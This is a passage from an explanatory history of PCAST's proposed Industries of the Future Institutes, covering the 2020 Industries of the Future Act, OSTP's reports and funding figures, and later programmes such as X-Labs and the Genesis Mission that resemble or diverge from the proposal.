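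PCAST was right that slow administration was a problem. GAO found that the Defense Department and DOE could take a long and unpredictable time to approve new projects or members at some institutes, and that neither department tracked how long approvals took. PCAST's minimal regulation would have helped, provided that the agencies supplying the seed money agreed to give up those approvals. Some of the approvals exist for reasons that PCAST's slides do not address. Since 2022, for example, the law has required the agencies to have a process for screening foreign-owned companies that want to join a manufacturing institute. An IotF Institute working on AI or quantum computing would presumably have needed a similar process.

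In 2022 Congress amended the Manufacturing USA law to require a strategy for retaining "domestic public benefits" from that program's institutes after federal funding stops, according to the amendment notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. PCAST included no such provision in its design, although it planned from the start for most of the federal funding to end.

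## What happened under Biden and afterwards

The proposal had no direct result after Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021. There is no sign that any agency issued the request for information that PCAST had suggested as a first step, or that anyone put forward a budget request or a bill for IotF Institutes.

The proposal also lost its sponsors, because each president picks a new PCAST. Biden signed the order for his on 27 January but did not announce most of its members until 22 September, so for eight months there was no full council to take up old recommendations. The phrase "Industries of the Future" lasted longer than the plan for the institutes because Congress had written it into law.

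### The Industries of the Future Act

Senator Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, introduced the Industries of the Future Act in January 2020 with one other Republican and two Democrats. PCAST did not recommend the institutes until that June, so the bill was not originally meant to create them. According to SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, Congress put the bill into the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021 and passed that act over Trump's veto. The act became law on 1 January 2021.

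The *Industries of the Future Act of 2020*, as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, required a report and a council. The director of OSTP had 120 days to send Congress the report, which had to define "industries of the future" and state how much the government was spending on civilian research in them. It also had to include plans to double the spending on AI and quantum information science by fiscal year 2022 and to raise the total for all the industries to $10 billion a year by 2025. Finally, it had to propose ways to attract money from outside the government, including through public-private partnerships, and provide drafts of any laws that the plans would need.

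The council would consist of federal employees and advise the OSTP director. One of its duties was to suggest "new partnerships and other multisector collaborations", and IotF Institutes would have fitted best there. But Congress ordered only advice and plans, including a plan to double spending. The Senate Commerce Committee's report on the bill, *Industries of the Future Act of 2020* (2020), states that the bill "would not create any new programs". The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to cost less than $500,000 over five years.

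The committee's version also gave the Office of Management and Budget a seat on the council. The final law doesn't, although the president could add one. The council is due to end on 1 January 2027.

In the same defence act, Congress told NSF to fund a network of AI research institutes if money was available, according to the text on govinfo. It also authorised a national semiconductor centre and a Manufacturing USA institute for semiconductors. So Congress was willing to create research institutes, but nobody had asked it to create the kind PCAST proposed.

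### OSTP's answer

OSTP's report was due on 1 May 2021. Four days late, OSTP sent its *Interim Progress Report on the Industries of the Future Act of 2020* (2021), which gave some spending figures and summarized Biden's own plans. Biden wanted $180 billion for research and technology, including $50 billion for NSF. He also wanted a new national laboratory, but for climate research.

The full report followed on 13 April 2022. In it, OSTP wrote that the government had "no standard definition" of Industries of the Future and that people mostly used the term for lists of emerging technologies. OSTP compiled a list of 13, which covered PCAST's five fields and added others such as semiconductors, batteries, cybersecurity, clean technology and nanotechnology.

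The longer list would have made PCAST's rule about combining two fields much weaker. Five fields can be paired in 10 ways, and 13 fields in 78. An institute that used AI to find better battery materials would qualify under the longer list but not under PCAST's.

OSTP's figures for AI and quantum research, in millions of dollars, were as follows:

| | 2019, actual | 2022, requested | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
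| AI (non-defence) | 1,115 | 1,670 | 50% |
| Quantum information science | 449 | 877 | 95% |
| Both | 1,564 | 2,547 | 63% |

Doubling the 2019 total would have taken $3,128 million, so Biden's request for 2022 was $581 million short. The request nearly doubled funding for quantum research, and AI accounts for almost all of the gap. The interim report had used the Trump administration's baseline, which was its 2020 budget proposal of $1,408.5 million for the two fields. Measured from that baseline, the total increases by 81%, and quantum funding slightly more than doubles. Both comparisons use Biden's request, although Congress had passed the actual 2022 budget a month before OSTP finished its report.

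The $10 billion target was easy to meet. OSTP counted $10.6 billion for 2022, made up of $7.8 billion for computing and networking (including AI), $0.9 billion for quantum research and $2.0 billion for nanotechnology. Some of this money is counted twice. OSTP acknowledged that a microelectronics project could count in full under both computing and nanotechnology. But the total also leaves out most biotechnology, because nobody keeps a complete inventory of it, and agencies spend billions of dollars a year on relevant biology.

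By the same method, the government had spent $11.3 billion in 2020, before the Act became law. That figure includes one-off supplemental funding, but it is above the target for 2025, so under such a broad definition the target did not require any new spending.

OSTP also set up the coordination council, 15 months after the law ordered it. It had seven members, one from OSTP and six who chaired existing government committees on subjects such as AI and manufacturing. Their first job was to help write the report in which the council was announced, and they were to meet at least every three months.

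For the part on partnerships, OSTP described existing programmes. It did not mention PCAST's institutes or send draft legislation. One of its examples was BioMADE, a manufacturing institute for making products with living cells, which the Defense Department set up in 2020 with $87 million. Companies, universities, non-profits and investors promised another $187 million. BioMADE combines biotechnology with advanced manufacturing and brings several sectors together, so it has much of what PCAST wanted. But the Defense Department created it while PCAST was still designing its own institutes.

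### Similar programmes under Biden

The Biden administration and Congress created or expanded several programmes that share features with the IotF Institutes. For each, another origin is better documented than PCAST's proposal.

NSF's AI institutes grew from seven in December 2020 to 18 by April 2022, and all 18 had industry partners. This growth fits PCAST's separate request for at least one AI institute in every state better than it fits the proposal for IotF Institutes. But PCAST deserves little of the credit, because the programme already existed and the defence act then directed NSF to build a network.

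NSF also got a new directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, which Congress first funded in March 2022. Its job is to help turn research into practical uses, and OSTP lists AI, quantum systems, advanced communications and biotechnology among its subjects. The directorate could have sponsored an IotF Institute, but it funds research and does not do it. Biden's plan attributed the idea for the directorate to "bipartisan proposals" in Congress.

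The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 wrote the directorate into law and provided about $11 billion for semiconductor research. It also authorised regional technology hubs, in which universities, companies, local governments and labour organisations work together to build up a local industry. NSF's Regional Innovation Engines, authorised by the same act, are similar and can each receive up to $160 million over ten years.

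These regional programmes have much in common with PCAST's June 2020 plan, in which the institutes would have been hubs for technology and jobs. An earlier bill on technology hubs, U.S. Senate (2021), even shares some of the plan's language, with its aim that the country "leads the industries of the future". But politicians of both parties used that phrase, so it is weak evidence that anyone was following PCAST. A hub under these programmes also doesn't have to combine two fields or do foundational research, because its main purpose is to help a region's economy.

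In October 2022 the government issued a request for information about new semiconductor research institutes. NIST's *Manufacturing USA Semiconductor Institutes* (2022) asked the public how to design them and what to require of them. PCAST had wanted the same questions asked about the IotF Institutes. NIST traced the idea for the semiconductor institutes to the 2021 defence act. Unlike PCAST's proposal, they had a law and a sponsoring agency behind them.

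Manufacturing USA was the easiest place to add institutes. Schwarber reported that Biden's first budget request included two new ones. House Science Committee Democrats later described legislation that would support more than ten, although authorising an institute doesn't fund it.

The nearest match to one of PCAST's flagships was an AI institute planned for this network. In Adhesives & Sealants Industry's *NIST Announces Competition for AI-Focused Manufacturing USA Institute*, Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said she was excited about AI's potential to "supercharge manufacturing". PCAST had proposed a flagship for AI and manufacturing in June 2020. NIST wanted companies, universities, federal laboratories and state and local governments to apply together, so the institute would also have included most of the sectors PCAST wanted. But Raimondo presented it as part of the administration's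 work on manufacturing, and anyone running a network of manufacturing institutes could have thought of adding one for AI without PCAST's proposal.

OSTP director Arati Prabhakar wrote in the office's *Quadrennial Science and Technology Review Report* (2024) that budget caps had constrained research funding across the agencies in fiscal year 2024. A new IotF Institute would have had to compete for seed money with programmes that already had staff and supporters in Congress.

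### Mission-driven organisations and X-Labs

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made Michael Kratsios director of OSTP. Kratsios was the member of the new administration most likely to revive the institutes. He had been the government's chief technology officer in 2020, and at the December meeting where PCAST approved the institutes report, he thanked the council for its contributions to the Industries of the Future (PCAST, 2020).

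Kratsios (2026) instead recommends "a new generation of mission-driven research organizations" in *Science: A New Golden Age*, a July 2026 report to the president. His diagnosis is close to PCAST's. He says researchers spend nearly half their time on paperwork, and many important problems are too large for a university laboratory, cross too many disciplines for one department and are too hard for a company to profit from. He also argues that practical problems often lead to new basic science, as Blunt did in December 2020.

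But the organisations he describes are smaller and simpler than an IotF Institute. He wants to fill a gap for projects that cost tens of millions of dollars, take about five years and need 10 to 100 people, whereas PCAST's range for its first institute started at 100. One of his main models is the focused research organisation, a non-profit that works on a single technical obstacle, such as a missing tool or data set, and closes when it finishes.

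The scientists Sam Rodriques and Adam Marblestone published a proposal for focused research organisations in September 2020, while PCAST was working on its institutes. Private donors have since paid for several, so by 2026 Kratsios could point to working examples. An IotF Institute would have needed federal seed money, four kinds of partner and a master agreement before it could start. This is probably a large part of why focused research organisations got further.

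The government's version is X-Labs, which NSF's technology directorate launched recently. The programme funds full-time teams in independent organisations, which manage themselves and receive money as they reach agreed milestones. Kratsios calls it the first federal programme designed specifically to fund independent research organisations outside universities.

The name comes from a proposal by Caleb Watney, who runs a think tank on innovation policy. In rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, he suggested funding 20 labs at $10 million to $50 million a year each, so the programme would cost between $200 million and $1 billion a year. Each award would last seven years, and at most 70% of the labs could get a second award. At least six of the first 20 would therefore lose their funding, making room for new ones.

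Watney agreed with PCAST that the National Laboratories are too bureaucratic and that a new kind of institution should complement them, but he disagreed about what form it should take. He thought existing research centres had mostly become loose collaborations of professors who each pursued their own projects, and he wanted organisations with clear leadership and a single staff. This is a serious objection to PCAST's design, in which four sectors would share control and many researchers would keep their existing employers. PCAST did plan for a full-time director, but the director would have answered to a board whose members would have had different goals.

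X-Labs would also rely on the government for much longer. Watney hoped that philanthropists might match the federal money, but he did not expect companies to take over the cost of basic science, so X-Labs would avoid the biggest weakness in PCAST's plan. But they would have less connection to the market, and they wouldn't have to combine any of the five fields or include all four sectors.

Kratsios cites Watney's proposal twice, along with the one by Rodriques and Marblestone, but none of his 185 endnotes cites PCAST's 2021 report. Watney names philanthropic institutes such as Janelia, the Allen Institute and the Arc Institute as models, but not PCAST's institutes. The history of X-Labs is therefore fairly clear, and it doesn't include the IotF Institutes.

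The closest thing to PCAST's idea in Kratsios's report is in a memo at the back on what agencies should emphasise in their budget requests for fiscal year 2028. Kratsios and the budget director, Russell Vought, want agencies to propose partnerships with industry that combine basic research with manufacturing research. These would employ career scientists, publish their basic discoveries, license particular manufacturing processes, be located next to factories and test sites, and support the regional economy.

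That is most of what PCAST proposed for an IotF Institute, and the memo also addresses one of the proposal's main problems, which is funding. Vought and Kratsios would generally expect companies to share the cost of later-stage work, but they would fund early manufacturing science on the same terms as foundational research. PCAST had wanted the partners to eventually pay most of the cost of all the work. The memo is also more likely to have an effect than PCAST's report was, because Vought's office reviews every agency's budget. But fiscal year 2028 doesn't begin until October 2027, and Congress would have to approve the money.

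Kratsios also praises an earlier research partnership that was an LLC, the legal form PCAST preferred. In 1997 a group of semiconductor companies formed EUV LLC and hired three DOE laboratories to develop a way to print chips with extreme ultraviolet light. By 2001 they had a prototype and had filed more than 150 patents, and all the most advanced chips now depend on the technology. So an LLC can organise such research well. But the laboratories were contractors, not equal partners, and Kratsios thinks such consortia work when the science is understood and the engineering remains. A European company also came to dominate the market, which is a good reason to settle in advance how the public will benefit.

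### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to use AI in scientific research. Its goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. DOE is connecting its supercomputers, data and scientific instruments to AI systems on a shared platform. By December it had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including AI companies, chip makers and cloud providers.

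The mission looks more like the June 2020 version of the institutes than the December one. DOE is in charge again, and it had to choose at least 20 scientific challenges in areas that include advanced manufacturing, biotechnology and quantum information science. The mission applies AI to all of them, so a challenge in any of these three areas combines two of PCAST's five fields. Two of these three combinations are the ones PCAST wanted for its flagships.

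Darío Gil is another link between PCAST and Genesis. He chaired the subcommittee on the Industries of the Future that reported to the council in June 2020 (PCAST, 2020). He became DOE's under secretary for science in September 2025, and DOE put him in charge of Genesis when it began. However, the institutes came from Sreeram's subcommittee, not Gil's. If the June report influenced Genesis at all, it more likely did so through the Accelerated Discovery Workflow, the report's plan for using AI throughout a research project.

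Both PCAST's workflow and Genesis use AI to suggest candidates for experiments to test. In the automated laboratories that Genesis supports, AI also chooses each experiment, robots carry it out, and the AI uses the results to choose the next one. One such laboratory, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley, makes new inorganic materials, the subject PCAST had in mind for its workflow.

Kratsios writes that a new material can take around 20 years to get from the laboratory into use, and that automated experiments could make this ten times faster. He takes the 20-year figure from a 2014 plan for the Materials Genome Initiative, the programme that PCAST wanted to speed up. His ideas may resemble PCAST's because both drew on the initiative, rather than because he borrowed from the council. Many researchers were also working on AI-guided experiments by 2020, and Kratsios does not credit PCAST with the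 idea.

Genesis is organised quite differently from an IotF Institute. Companies can sign agreements with DOE, but they don't become equal partners in running the programme, and nobody expects them to take over most of its cost. The work also goes through the 17 National Laboratories, whose rules were one of PCAST's main reasons for wanting a new institution. In the same report, Kratsios complains that the laboratories' licensing and partnership processes "remain slow" and recommends simplifying them.
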